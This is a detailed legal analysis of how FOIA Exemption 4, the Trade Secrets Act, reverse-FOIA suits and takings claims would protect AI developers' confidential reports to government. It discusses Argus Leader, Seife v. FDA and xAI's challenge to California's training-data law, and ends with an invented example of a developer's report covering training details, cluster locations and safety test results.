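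Exemption 4 can also protect parts of a document that officials wrote, if those parts repeat or rework what a company told them. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit applied the exemption to Federal Aviation Administration documents that incorporated information from outside the government, in a case about the Boeing 737 Max. In the 2015 case about the pilot security program, the companies' names counted as "obtained from a person" even in purely internal e-mails.

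The exemption generally does not cover what the government finds out by itself. In 1969 a federal court in New York held that the Veterans Administration had not obtained its test data on hearing aids "from a person," as the exemption requires. The manufacturers had supplied only the hearing aids, and the agency had tested them with its own staff and equipment. In 2004, however, the Ninth Circuit held that inspectors' notes on the weight, color and sugar content of a company's raisins did qualify, although the inspectors had made the observations during visits to the plant. These rulings are hard to reconcile, and they leave doubt about whether the exemption covers results that government staff get by testing a company's product.

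When a report contains a company's information, the agency has to separate that information from its own analysis. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington would not accept without an explanation that every part of a document written by Federal Communications Commission staff had come from a company.

### The old tests for confidentiality

FOIA does not define "confidential". Some early courts asked whether the government had promised secrecy, and others also asked whether the submitter normally kept such information from the public. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit replaced these approaches in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*. Citing what members of Congress had said about the bill, it held that commercial information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to get necessary information or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position.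 Later courts also protected information whose release would make a government program less effective.

The D.C. Circuit reconsidered this test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the case about the nuclear safety reports. The full court kept *National Parks*, mainly out of respect for precedent, but limited it to information that companies had to submit. An agency could withhold voluntarily submitted information by showing only that the submitter did not customarily release it to the public.

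So a company that volunteered a report had better protection than one that was required to send the same report. A practical reason for this was that a volunteer who fears publication can stop sending reports. But Exemption 4 uses the word "confidential" only once, and the court had given it two meanings.

### The Argus Leader case

The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, was investigating possible fraud in the food-stamp program. It asked the Department of Agriculture for the name and address of every store that accepted food stamps, and for the amount each store had redeemed in each of five years. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the amounts.

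The department first won in the trial court by relying on a confidentiality statute under Exemption 3. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit held that the statute did not cover the amounts, so the department had to rely on Exemption 4. BIS might also have to rely on Exemption 4 if a court rejected its use of the DPA clause.

According to the Department of Justice's October 2019 guidance, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the trial judge heard two days of evidence, including testimony from three retail chains, and found the predictions of competitive harm too speculative. The Department of Agriculture chose not to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocers, joined the case to appeal in its place. The Institute lost in the Eighth Circuit and then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

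The newspaper argued that the grocers had no standing to appeal because, even if they won, the department could still choose to release the figures. The Court disagreed because the department had stated firmly that it would not disclose the figures unless a court ordered it to. Disclosure would also probably cost the stores some money, whether or not the harm was "substantial".

The Court ruled for the grocers on June 24, 2019. Justice Gorsuch, writing for six justices, looked for the ordinary meaning of "confidential" when Congress passed FOIA in 1966. Dictionaries of the time defined it as private or secret. As the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a summary of the decision, sets out, the Court drew two possible conditions from them:

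- the owner customarily keeps the information private, or at least closely held;
- the party that receives it gives some assurance that it will stay secret.

The Court held that information is confidential only if its owner keeps it private. It did not decide whether the government must also promise confidentiality. The stores' food-stamp figures were confidential either way, because the stores did not disclose them and the government had long promised to keep them private.

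None of the dictionaries or early cases mentioned substantial competitive harm. Gorsuch criticized the *National Parks* court for starting with selected passages of legislative history instead of the text. The newspaper argued for keeping the harm test because "confidential commercial information" was an established legal term that implied such harm, but that phrase does not appear in Exemption 4. The newspaper also pointed out that Congress had used similar wording in laws passed after *National Parks*. The Court answered that those laws did not show what Congress had meant in 1966. It also saw no good reason to give "confidential" one meaning for compelled submissions and another for voluntary ones.

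Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, agreed that the *National Parks* test was too strict. But he would have required the agency to show that release would cause "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests, beyond embarrassment. He reasoned that people use FOIA to get information that is not already public, so a company's keeping it private cannot alone justify withholding it. He worried that FOIA would be useless for examining relations between government and business whenever both preferred secrecy. Gorsuch called this a policy argument and replied that Congress had also wanted to reassure companies so that they would cooperate with federal programs.

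The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the public might see less information and that some companies might become more willing to supply it. Greater willingness is a weaker justification when reports are compelled, because companies have to answer anyway, although a company that trusts the agency may answer in more detail. Varadarajan objects that the new test defers too much to a company's own secrecy practices.

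### Promises of privacy

The Justice Department advises other agencies on FOIA, and it gave them a short procedure for applying the new test. The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information*, which it updated in November 2022, works as follows:

1. Ask whether the submitter customarily keeps the information private. If not, it is not confidential.
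2. If the submitter does keep it private, ask whether the government gave an express or implied assurance of confidentiality. If it did, the information is confidential.
3. If there was no assurance, ask whether the government indicated that it would publish the information. If it did, the information normally loses its protection. If the government gave no indication either way, the information is confidential.

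Silence therefore works in the submitter's favor under the department's procedure.

An agency can give an express assurance of confidentiality in a letter, on its website or in a regulation. The Department of Agriculture used regulations to protect the stores' figures, and the BIS rule that treats all survey answers as confidential should work the same way.

For implied assurances, the Justice Department drew on *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), a Supreme Court case about FBI informants. The Court refused to assume that every FBI source speaks in confidence, but allowed judges to infer a promise of confidentiality from the circumstances. In a business case, an agency would look at how it has treated similar information. Companies can reasonably expect an agency to keep protecting a type of report it has protected for years, but they cannot normally expect secrecy for a type of record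 it has always released or for the prices the government pays them.

Courts have not settled whether an assurance is necessary. Several judges in the federal district court in Washington have treated the lack of an assurance as only one factor. Others, there and in California, have assumed that the law requires an assurance and then found that the agency gave one, sometimes by implication. The D.C. Circuit left the question open in *CREW* because the parties did not dispute it.

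Judges agree more about what happens when an agency announces that it will publish information. In 2020 a court in California held that the Labor Department could not withhold information it had said it intended to post online, no matter how private the companies had kept it.

Vague warnings are more troublesome. In 2021, a California court held that a loan application had not promised confidentiality because it mentioned FOIA and the Privacy Act, which the court read as a warning that the agency might disclose the information. The same year, a court in Washington took a similar view of a notice that listed other agencies and the media among possible recipients. These rulings are hard to reconcile with *Landano*, where the Supreme Court said people can speak in confidence even if they know a limited number of others will hear what they said. Still, the rulings give a company good reason to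 read an agency's form closely and to ask for a written assurance if the form contains a warning.

Courts also require proof that the submitter kept the information confidential. Judges look at who inside the company can see the information, whether the company marks its documents, whether it uses confidentiality agreements and whether the information is already public. In one case, a borrower could not keep its street address confidential because the address appeared on its website. A missing precaution does not always defeat a confidentiality claim. In 2022 a California court accepted that a user guide was confidential without signed nondisclosure agreements, because the rest of the record showed that the company and the government had treated it as confidential.

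Agencies have lost cases because their evidence came in the wrong form. In a 2021 case, the Fish and Wildlife Service relied on companies' written objections, most of which were neither notarized nor signed under penalty of perjury. The judge refused to consider them. The Department of Justice's 2019 guidance accepted evidence of general industry practice, which the grocers had used in *Argus Leader*. But in 2022 a judge held that an agency's impressions of an industry could not prove how particular companies treated their information. *Exemption 4*, the department's later training slides, tells officials to focus on the submitter rather than on industry practice. A company's safest course is to provide a sworn statement from someone who knows how it protects the information.

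Information that is not "confidential" can still qualify if it is "privileged". Courts have mostly applied this word to communications between a company and its lawyers. In 2017, a judge in Washington protected an e-mail that asked a lawyer for advice but not a reply on which a lawyer was only copied. In 1996, one court held that a company kept the privilege for its lawyers' analyses even after giving them to a federal agency. Few decisions address this point, so other courts may disagree.

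### Does the foreseeable-harm rule bring competitive harm back?

Before the Supreme Court decided *Argus Leader*, Congress had added a foreseeable-harm rule to FOIA through the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016. Under this rule, an agency that withholds a record must normally foresee harm to "an interest protected by an exemption". Congress took the wording from a 2009 Justice Department memorandum because it thought some agencies were overusing the exemptions. The request in *Argus Leader* predated the act, so the Court did not consider the rule. According to the law firm Crowell's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm*, several requesters have since argued that the act in effect wrote *National Parks* into the statute.

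The argument depends on which interest Exemption 4 protects, and in 2019 two district courts gave different answers. The California court in *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* held that the interest is the privacy of the information. Releasing private information always destroys its privacy, so on this view an agency that has proved confidentiality has little left to prove. According to the Department of Justice's *Seife v. FDA* (2020), the California court saw the demand for proof of competitive harm as an attempt to get around the Supreme Court's ruling.

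A court in Washington held in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Customs and Border Protection* that the interests the exemption protects are the submitter's economic or business interests. It required the agency to explain how release would genuinely harm them and so discourage others from giving the government similar information. The judge cited Justice Breyer's opinion and acknowledged that the 2016 rule partly replaces the old competitive-harm test.

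The Second Circuit was the first appeals court to decide the question. Charles Seife, a science writer, had asked the FDA for records on Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. FDA reviewers had unanimously recommended against approval because of weaknesses in the clinical studies, but a senior official overrode them. The agency gave Seife about 45,000 pages, with redactions that included parts of the reports on two studies of the same 12 patients. On appeal, Seife accepted that Exemption 4 covered the redacted material but argued that the FDA had not shown foreseeable harm.

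In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), Seife argued that the agency had to prove a loss in the economic value of the company's information, measured much like money damages. The FDA and the manufacturer, Sarepta, argued that losing confidentiality was harm enough. The court held that Exemption 4 protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests, so the agency must show foreseeable harm to those interests. It ruled for the FDA because the sworn statements in the case showed such harm.

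The Second Circuit's reading is more convincing than the California court's because Congress meant the 2016 rule to add a separate requirement. If privacy were the protected interest, the rule would almost never change the outcome of a dispute over confidential information. SMU's *First Amendment Clinics Win Battle Over 2016 FOIA Amendments Meaning* quotes one of Seife's lawyers making a similar point, that the government must show an unfavorable effect on the company's commercial or financial interests. All three law clinics that worked on the case considered the opinion a win for requesters, although their client lost.

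The rule only partly restores *National Parks*, because the harm no longer has to be substantial and financial harm counts even if it does not help a competitor. In a 2021 case, a judge in Washington accepted that releasing a report on a bank's defenses against financial crime could help its competitors and discourage other companies from cooperating with the government. But the agency has to be specific about the harm. In 2022 another judge there agreed in general that the Federal Communications Commission had reason to fear competitive harm and less candor from companies, but found its explanation too vague for the agency to win without further proceedings.

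The Ninth Circuit left the matter open for California in its 2025 ruling on workforce reports, because it found that the reports were not commercial. Requesters can always sue in Washington, D.C., and have good reason to do so rather than sue in northern California. But district court rulings do not bind other judges, so a requester cannot be certain of getting the stricter test.

An agency may avoid the harm question if another law prohibits disclosure, and the Trade Secrets Act is the obvious candidate. Before *Argus Leader*, the D.C. Circuit held that the act covered at least everything in Exemption 4. If that is still true and the act counts as a prohibition for this purpose, the foreseeable-harm rule would have almost no effect on Exemption 4. The Ninth Circuit left that question open as well.

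Whatever the answer, agencies are supposed to consider harm before they refuse a request. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Foreseeable Harm Standard* notes that the attorney general told agencies in 2022 to address the rule in their final response letters. An agency could satisfy that instruction with a sentence saying that it considered the rule, but a court would want to know what harm the agency expected and why.

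### Releasing the rest of a document

Under Exemption 4, as under other exemptions, an agency must release the rest of a partly exempt document if it can reasonably separate the exempt parts. When the D.C. Circuit sent the *CREW* case back, it told the district court to make an express finding on this point if it decided that any of the identifying information was exempt.

In that case, the Bureau of Prisons claimed that the contracts' prices, quantities and expiration dates could reveal who the suppliers were, not that the suppliers kept each of these details private. It therefore had to explain how each detail would identify a company, alone or in combination with others, and could not rely on a general statement that the contracts were sensitive.

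Submitters often take part in redacting records. Sarepta and the FDA spent August 2017 adding and removing redactions in the drug study reports. The trial judge later told Sarepta to check again that it had not hidden anything already public, and Seife eventually received unredacted copies of some pages. The Bureau of Prisons made a similar mistake in *CREW*, discovering during the appeal that seven records it had withheld in full were already available, with limited redactions, in the files of another lawsuit.

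The government cannot use an exemption to withhold information that it has officially placed in a permanent public record. The requester must identify the exact information that is already public. In *CREW*, for example, the earlier release of some expiration dates could not by itself require the bureau to disclose different ones.

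## The Trade Secrets Act and what a company can do about a disclosure

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. Even if Exemption 4 plainly covers a company's training plans, the agency can choose to release them unless another law prohibits the release. For most business information, that law is the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905. Prosecutors rarely use this criminal statute. It matters more in civil suits, where a company can ask a judge to block a release that would violate the Act. After a release, the company can usually seek only money, and it has few legal ways to get it.

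### What the Act covers and whom it binds

The Act applies to information that reaches federal employees through their work, including anything in a report that a company files with an agency. The information must relate to "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", or to a person's or firm's identity, confidential statistics, income, profits, losses or spending. The list may be so varied because Congress assembled the section in 1948 from three older laws, one of them about customs duties. The D.C. Circuit has read the Act as covering practically any commercial or financial data that a federal employee collects.

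Unlike the DPA clause, the Trade Secrets Act has no expiry date, and it applies whichever power the government used to get the information. It covers an AI developer's answers to a BIS survey and the same facts in an export license application. It applies even if the company did not ask for secrecy.

The Seventh Circuit took a narrower view of the Act in a 1984 case between General Electric and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It thought Congress had almost certainly meant to protect only secrets whose disclosure could be "devastating to the owners and not just harmful". On that reading, the Act would not cover many ordinary business facts.

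The Act applies to federal officers and employees and to a few other groups. Since 2002 these have included private-sector employees assigned to an agency under a federal exchange program, so an AI company's engineer on such an assignment could be prosecuted for revealing a rival's secrets. The Act does not cover most contractors.

An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine was $1,000 until 1996 and is now usually $100,000 under the general sentencing law. The Act also requires the offender's removal from office or employment, which the DPA clause does not.

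### Prosecutions are rare

The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived section of its manual for prosecutors, takes the elements of the crime from *United States v. Wallington*, a 1989 Fifth Circuit decision. The government must prove that the defendant was a federal officer or employee, disclosed confidential information, and knew that agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure. An honest mistake would therefore probably not be a crime, as with the DPA clause.

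The manual also protects officials who release records in a good-faith effort to comply with FOIA. To charge such an official, prosecutors must use a different statute, such as the one on theft of government property. So a FOIA officer who misjudges whether a company's safety results are exempt has little reason to fear prison.

Prosecutions under section 1905 are uncommon. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a Syracuse University research center that tracks federal prosecutions, lists two in fiscal year 2026, as of August. It does not show whether either involved a company's secrets. The Fifth Circuit affirmed a conviction under the Act in *Wallington*, so the legal scholar Morten (2022) appears to be wrong in stating, in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets for Public Good*, that the Act's criminal penalties had never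 been applied. For most officials, losing a job or a security clearance is probably a more realistic threat than a criminal charge.

### What "authorized by law" means

The Act forbids disclosure only "to any extent not authorized by law". The Supreme Court interpreted those words in *Chrysler Corporation v. Brown* (1979). As a federal contractor, Chrysler had to give the government reports on its employment of women and minorities. When the government decided to release some of these reports under FOIA, Chrysler sued to stop it. The government argued that Labor Department regulations authorized the release.

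The Court held that a regulation can authorize a disclosure if it has the force of law. To have that force, it must be a substantive rule that affects people's rights and obligations, and the agency must have adopted it through the proper procedure, which usually means publishing a proposal and taking comments. The regulation must also have a "nexus", or connection, to some power that Congress delegated to the agency. The Labor Department's regulations did not qualify. The government had relied partly on the federal housekeeping statute, which lets departments manage their own records, but the Court held that this general power does not authorize disclosures that the Trade Secrets Act would otherwise forbid.

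An agency with a more specific statute can meet the test fairly easily. The statute does not have to mention trade secrets, as long as the disclosure rule is reasonably within what Congress contemplated when it gave the agency its authority. Morten therefore argues that the Act mostly limits how an agency may disclose secrets. On this view, if the agency's own statute permits disclosure, the agency can adopt a rule and then publish even genuine trade secrets.

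Morten's examples suggest that agencies seldom try to disclose companies' secrets. A rule from the 1970s lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reveal pesticide formulas at public hearings, but he found no sign that the agency had ever used it to publish pesticide data. In 2001 the FDA proposed a rule that would have let it disclose secret safety data on gene therapies, but later withdrew it. In 1982 a federal court in Maryland found that a NASA disclosure rule failed the *Chrysler* test. The legal argument is sound within its limits, but an agency that relied on it would have little precedent for publishing valuable secrets over a company's objection.

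Agencies also cite the Act as if it were an absolute ban on disclosure. In 2020, when outside groups wanted details of the flight control system involved in two fatal 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration said the Act prohibited it from disclosing companies' proprietary information, including Boeing's. Morten thinks the agency was mistaken, because Congress has not categorically barred it from disclosing trade secrets.

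Some agencies have less power to authorize disclosure by regulation. The Federal Trade Commission's own statute forbids it to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, so it could not use a regulation to permit itself to do so. Similarly, a BIS regulation could not override section 705(d) of the DPA, which protects survey answers. But if the Under Secretary who runs BIS used that section's national-defense exception, the decision would presumably also count as authorization under the Trade Secrets Act, so one official could lift both protections.

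### How the Act fits with FOIA

If no FOIA exemption covers a record, the agency must release it. The Trade Secrets Act does not prevent the release, because FOIA is itself a law that authorizes disclosure. A House committee explained this when Congress amended FOIA in 1976. For the same reason, an agency cannot avoid the tests of Exemption 4 by citing the Trade Secrets Act as a secrecy statute under Exemption 3.

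If Exemption 4 covers the record, the Trade Secrets Act bars the agency from releasing it unless another statute or a valid regulation authorizes the release.

How often this happens depends on whether the Act covers everything that Exemption 4 covers. In *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987), another dispute over a contractor's workforce data, the D.C. Circuit held that the Act was at least "co-extensive" with the exemption. In the court's view, Congress wanted to "forestall casual or thoughtless divulgence" and to leave the decision to disclose to someone with the power to make it law. The court nevertheless upheld the Labor Department's decision to release CNA's data because the department's predictions about the effects of release were at least as plausible as the company's.

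*Argus Leader* broadened Exemption 4 while the wording of the Trade Secrets Act stayed the same, so the two may no longer cover the same information. The Department of Justice acknowledges this possibility, and the Ninth Circuit declined to decide the question in 2022. Morten reads *Argus Leader* as implying that the Act is now narrower than Exemption 4. If so, an agency may withhold some private business information that it could also choose to release.

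That category is probably small in Washington, D.C., where *CNA* is still binding. The D.C. Circuit based its view of the Act on the breadth of the statute's list, and that reasoning does not depend on the old competitive-harm test. The category could be large in a court that followed the Seventh Circuit's narrower reading.

It is unclear whether the Act counts as a prohibition that excuses an agency from showing foreseeable harm. The Act prohibits only disclosures that no law authorizes, and FOIA authorizes every release it requires. The question is circular because whether FOIA requires a release depends on whether the Act prohibits it, which in turn depends on whether FOIA requires it. The trial judge in *Seife* found that the FDA had shown foreseeable harm, so the judge did not need to decide whether the Act applied. An agency defending a refusal would be wise to show harm as well.

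### From the request to the agency's decision

If a journalist requests an AI developer's survey answers from BIS, the agency generally has to notify the developer before releasing them. Executive Order 12600 (1987) requires agencies to have procedures for this notice. According to *Reverse FOIA*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's FOIA guide, an agency must notify any submitter that marked its information as confidential, and any submitter whose confidential commercial information the agency may have to disclose. There are a few exceptions, such as when the agency has already decided to withhold the record or the information is already public.

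The order applies only to FOIA requests, so it does not entitle a company to a warning when an official plans to include the company's figures in a speech or published report. The company can still sue if it finds out in time, as other submitters have done over planned disclosures that did not come from a FOIA request.

The order still defines confidential commercial information by the old standard of substantial competitive harm, but the Justice Department's regulation no longer uses that phrase. Since *Argus Leader*, the department has told agencies to use the notice to gather the facts they need to apply the new test of confidentiality.

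The company then has a "reasonable period of time" to object. It should treat this as its main chance to present evidence, because a judge reviewing the agency's decision will normally consider only what the agency had before it. In 1998 a federal court in Missouri refused to consider sworn statements from a company, TRIFID, because TRIFID had not given them to the agency during the administrative process. A short letter calling the information sensitive may satisfy the agency but would leave the company with little evidence to show a judge.

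Companies also have to meet requests for detail. In a 1993 case, the Securities and Exchange Commission gave a company repeated chances to support its claim and far more time than the rules required. The company did not supply the further support the commission requested, and the court upheld the commission's decision to reject much of the claim.

The agency must consider the company's objections carefully. If it still decides to release the record, it must explain in writing why it rejected them and set a release date that leaves the company time to sue. The order says it creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, but agencies have put its steps into their own regulations, and a judge may review the decision more closely if the process was seriously defective.

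### The requester's suit and the company's suit

A requester challenges a refusal by suing under FOIA. A company that wants to stop a release brings what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit.

A company can sue to block a disclosure under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), arguing that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. The APA, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, allows a court to set aside a decision that is arbitrary or "not in accordance with law". The company cannot sue directly under FOIA or the Trade Secrets Act. In *Chrysler*, the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions do not require agencies to withhold information and give a submitter no right to block its disclosure. It also held that the Trade Secrets Act, as a criminal statute, does not let private parties sue.

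The two suits can concern the same pages, but the rules differ:

| | Requester sues for release | Company sues to prevent release |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | FOIA | APA |
| Burden of proof | On the agency | On the company |
| Review | The judge decides afresh | The judge asks whether the decision was arbitrary or unlawful |
| Evidence | The agency can submit new sworn statements | Normally only the agency's existing record |

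These rules favor disclosure. An agency that withholds a record has to persuade a judge who owes its conclusion no special deference, while an agency that releases one only has to show that it considered the relevant factors and made no clear error of judgment. If a company challenges a release and the two sides' predictions of harm are equally plausible, the agency wins. A company would therefore much rather persuade the agency to withhold a record than challenge a decision to release it.

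Companies win some of these cases, usually because the agency did careless work. In 1992 a federal judge in Washington permanently barred NASA from releasing McDonnell Douglas's information because NASA had dismissed the company's evidence as insufficient or not credible without offering any of its own. In another dispute between the two in 1995, the court refused to send the case back for NASA to improve its record, saying the agency was not entitled to a second chance. More often, the D.C. Circuit has returned incomplete decisions to agencies for a better explanation, which gives the company time but no lasting protection.

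Judges do not always defer to agencies as much as the standard suggests. In 2004, the D.C. Circuit partly reversed a ruling for the Air Force in a dispute over disclosing McDonnell Douglas's contract prices. Judge Garland dissented, complaining that the majority had replaced the agency's reasoning with an economic theory "of the court's own invention".

A court can dismiss a reverse-FOIA suit because of timing, without considering whether the information is protected. The company cannot sue until the agency has made a final decision to release the record. If the requester withdraws the request, the dispute ends. Once the agency has released the record, the court can no longer block its release.

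A company can also lose its claim because of a ruling in someone else's case. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, sued to stop the Labor Department from releasing the company's workforce report. But a court had already held, in a requester's FOIA suit, that Exemption 4 did not cover the report. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that this earlier decision defeated Synopsys's claim under the Trade Secrets Act. A company that learns of a requester's suit should consider joining it at once rather than waiting for the agency to lose.

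### What a company can recover after a release

A court can occasionally limit the damage from a disclosure. In 1993 a federal judge in Oregon temporarily barred a requester from passing on a secret chemical formula that an agency had released by mistake. Such an order is useful while only one person has the document, but not once it is online.

Getting money from the government is harder. Neither the APA nor the Trade Secrets Act provides damages. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets owners sue private parties that misappropriate their trade secrets, but not the federal government.

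The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some suits over wrongful acts by federal employees, is more promising. In 2005 the D.C. Circuit let a drug maker, Jerome Stevens, pursue such a claim after the FDA posted its manufacturing secrets on the agency's website. The government is normally immune when officials exercise discretion on policy, but the court reasoned that officials had no discretion to disclose trade secrets because the Trade Secrets Act made it a crime, even though the company could not sue under that Act.

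A company's constitutional claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose if state law recognizes them as property. Monsanto had given the EPA health, safety and environmental data to get permission to sell its pesticides. Congress later allowed the agency to publish much of this data and to use it when considering competitors' applications.

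Whether that was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide law let companies designate trade secrets and barred the EPA from disclosing them. The Court held that this explicit guarantee gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation of secrecy, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such expectation for data submitted after the law changed in 1978, because it knew the new terms and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell.

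Before 1972 the pesticide law made no promise of confidentiality, and Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act. The Court held that the Act "is not a guarantee of confidentiality to submitters of data", especially in an industry that had long been the focus of public concern and regulation. An AI developer would therefore need something more specific than the Act to support a takings claim.

Section 705(d) of the DPA might be specific enough, because it promises confidentiality to any company that asks. The government would reply that the promise has always had a national-defense exception, so a company could not reasonably expect secrecy if an official invoked that exception. The developer would have a good argument that its position differs from Monsanto's in its later submissions, because Monsanto chose to submit data in return for permission to sell its products, while a company must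 answer a mandatory survey and gets nothing in return. No court appears to have decided how *Monsanto* applies to the DPA clause.

A company with such a claim would normally sue under the Tucker Act, which lets people seek money from the United States for takings and broken contracts. Claims above $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims, and the company generally has six years to file. Because this remedy exists, the Supreme Court refused to block the EPA's disclosures and left Monsanto to seek compensation afterward. A takings claim is therefore unlikely to prevent a disclosure. The company would also have to prove what the secret was worth, which is difficult for a training method that it has never sold or licensed.

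A takings claim under the Tucker Act is most useful when the government disclosed the information on purpose. Courts generally treat a taking as an authorized act of government, so a leak by an employee who broke the rules would better fit a tort claim. If an official signed a binding confidentiality agreement with the company, a suit for breach of contract might be simpler than either.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

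A takings argument about AI secrets is now before the courts, although the case concerns a state law that requires companies to publish information themselves. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, the datasets' sources and scale, whether they include personal information or copyrighted works, and how the company processed them. The law applies to models released since the start of 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

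xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets by forcing it to publish them, violated its freedom of speech, and was too vague. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) separates the first argument, a takings argument, into two claims.

xAI's more aggressive claim is that the law is an outright seizure of property. Hattingh knows of no trade secret owner who has won on that theory. The more conventional claim is that the law interferes with the company's property so much that it amounts to a taking. A court would judge that claim by weighing the economic damage, the nature and public purpose of the government's action, and whether the company had reasonably relied on keeping the information secret.

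Hattingh doubts that xAI can show much damage. A company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries. He also argues that xAI could not reasonably have expected a new industry to remain unregulated. But he finds some merit in the argument that California might have served part of the public interest by requiring companies to report only to a regulator.

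On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he accepted xAI's right to sue, partly because California would not rule out enforcing the law against the company. But the takings claim required xAI to show that the law would force it to disclose actual trade secrets. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, Bernal agreed that training data could be a trade secret in principle. He found that xAI had not shown that its own datasets or methods were uniquely sensitive compared with those of its competitors.

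Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about AI development. But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". A company needs to show more than a possibility to get this kind of order, but xAI could still win with better evidence.

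xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief in May (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). On November 18 the company asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the ruling, and the court had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

Even a clear loss for xAI would not settle whether a developer could win compensation for a federal agency's disclosure. California never promised xAI secrecy, whereas BIS treats survey answers as confidential by regulation. A developer suing over the release of its answers would therefore have a stronger argument that it reasonably expected confidentiality. It would still have to identify the specific secret and prove that it was valuable, which xAI has so far failed to do. Developers that may want to sue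 should record, before they submit anything, which details competitors lack and what those details cost to develop.

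## How the rules apply to training details, cluster locations and safety results

Suppose that mandatory reporting returns in roughly the form BIS proposed in 2024. A developer called Larkspur sends BIS its quarterly answers, and a journalist requests them under FOIA. Larkspur, its report and the journalist are all invented. The report has three parts:

1. **Training.** Larkspur will start a run of just over 10^26 operations on March 1, using 100,000 chips, and expects to finish on March 30. It describes its mix of training data, a new method that saves computation, and how it protects the model's weights.
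2. **Cluster.** The chips are at a site in Ohio. Larkspur gives the address, the computing power, a plan of the buildings and the network that links them, and the guards' schedule.
3. **Safety.** In red-team tests, a model that Larkspur has not yet released broke into the software that controls a city's water pumps in 11 of 40 attempts. Larkspur names the software, includes the testers' prompts and explains how it will stop users from repeating the attack.

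### Protections that cover the whole report

Section 705(d) of the DPA would cover all three parts, because BIS would demand them under section 705 and BIS's regulations treat every survey answer as confidential. The Trade Secrets Act would probably cover them too, since its list includes "processes", "operations" and "apparatus". An official who knowingly gave the journalist any part without legal authority would risk prosecution. This is the most certain conclusion in the example, although the part that relies on the DPA depends on Congress keeping the act in force.

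The outcome of the FOIA request is less predictable. If a court accepts section 705(d) as an Exemption 3 statute, BIS can withhold the entire report, including sentences whose release would harm nobody. If not, BIS has to justify withholding each part of the report under Exemption 4.

BIS's regulation would count as an assurance of confidentiality for every piece, so the parties would argue about the remaining tests.

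### Training details

The new training method has the best protection of anything in the report. It should qualify as a trade secret because it is a process for making a product and took effort to develop. A requester might object that a model is not a "trade commodity" when customers only pay for access to it, but that is a weak basis for ordering the method's release.

Quantities are harder to classify. Courts have treated the amount of menthol in a cigarette brand as a trade secret, but the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA also cites a 2007 Oregon decision that the quantity and quality of a mine's ore reserve were not a trade secret. The amount of computation in a training run is more like the amount of menthol, since it goes into making the product. If a judge disagreed, BIS could still argue that the figure is confidential commercial information. In 2017 a judge in Washington found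 that a company's work plans were commercial because they concerned its business operations, and a schedule for training the next model is also a work plan.

A journalist who could sue in California might have a better chance of obtaining the start date of a training run. The Ninth Circuit's definition of "commercial" covers information that someone made to sell or that describes an exchange for profit, and a start date does not obviously fit either description. The training method would still be protected there as a trade secret.

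Harm should be easy to show for most of this part. A competitor that knew when Larkspur's training run would end could time its own release to come first. The description of how Larkspur protects its weights could help a thief steal the product itself.

#### Why a few facts reveal more together

BIS could not hide the size of the run just by blacking out "10^26". Four factors determine the number:

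operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak performance that the chips achieve in practice. Larkspur's 100,000 chips, at 10^15 operations per second each, have a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilization they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

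The journalist can do the same calculation in reverse. The number of chips, their type and the two dates are known, so the journalist has to guess only the utilization. A guess of 30% gives 7.5 × 10^25 operations and a guess of 50% gives 1.25 × 10^26, both within 25% of the true figure. If BIS also released the number of operations, a competitor could calculate the utilization, which Larkspur did not report and which measures how well its engineers use expensive hardware.

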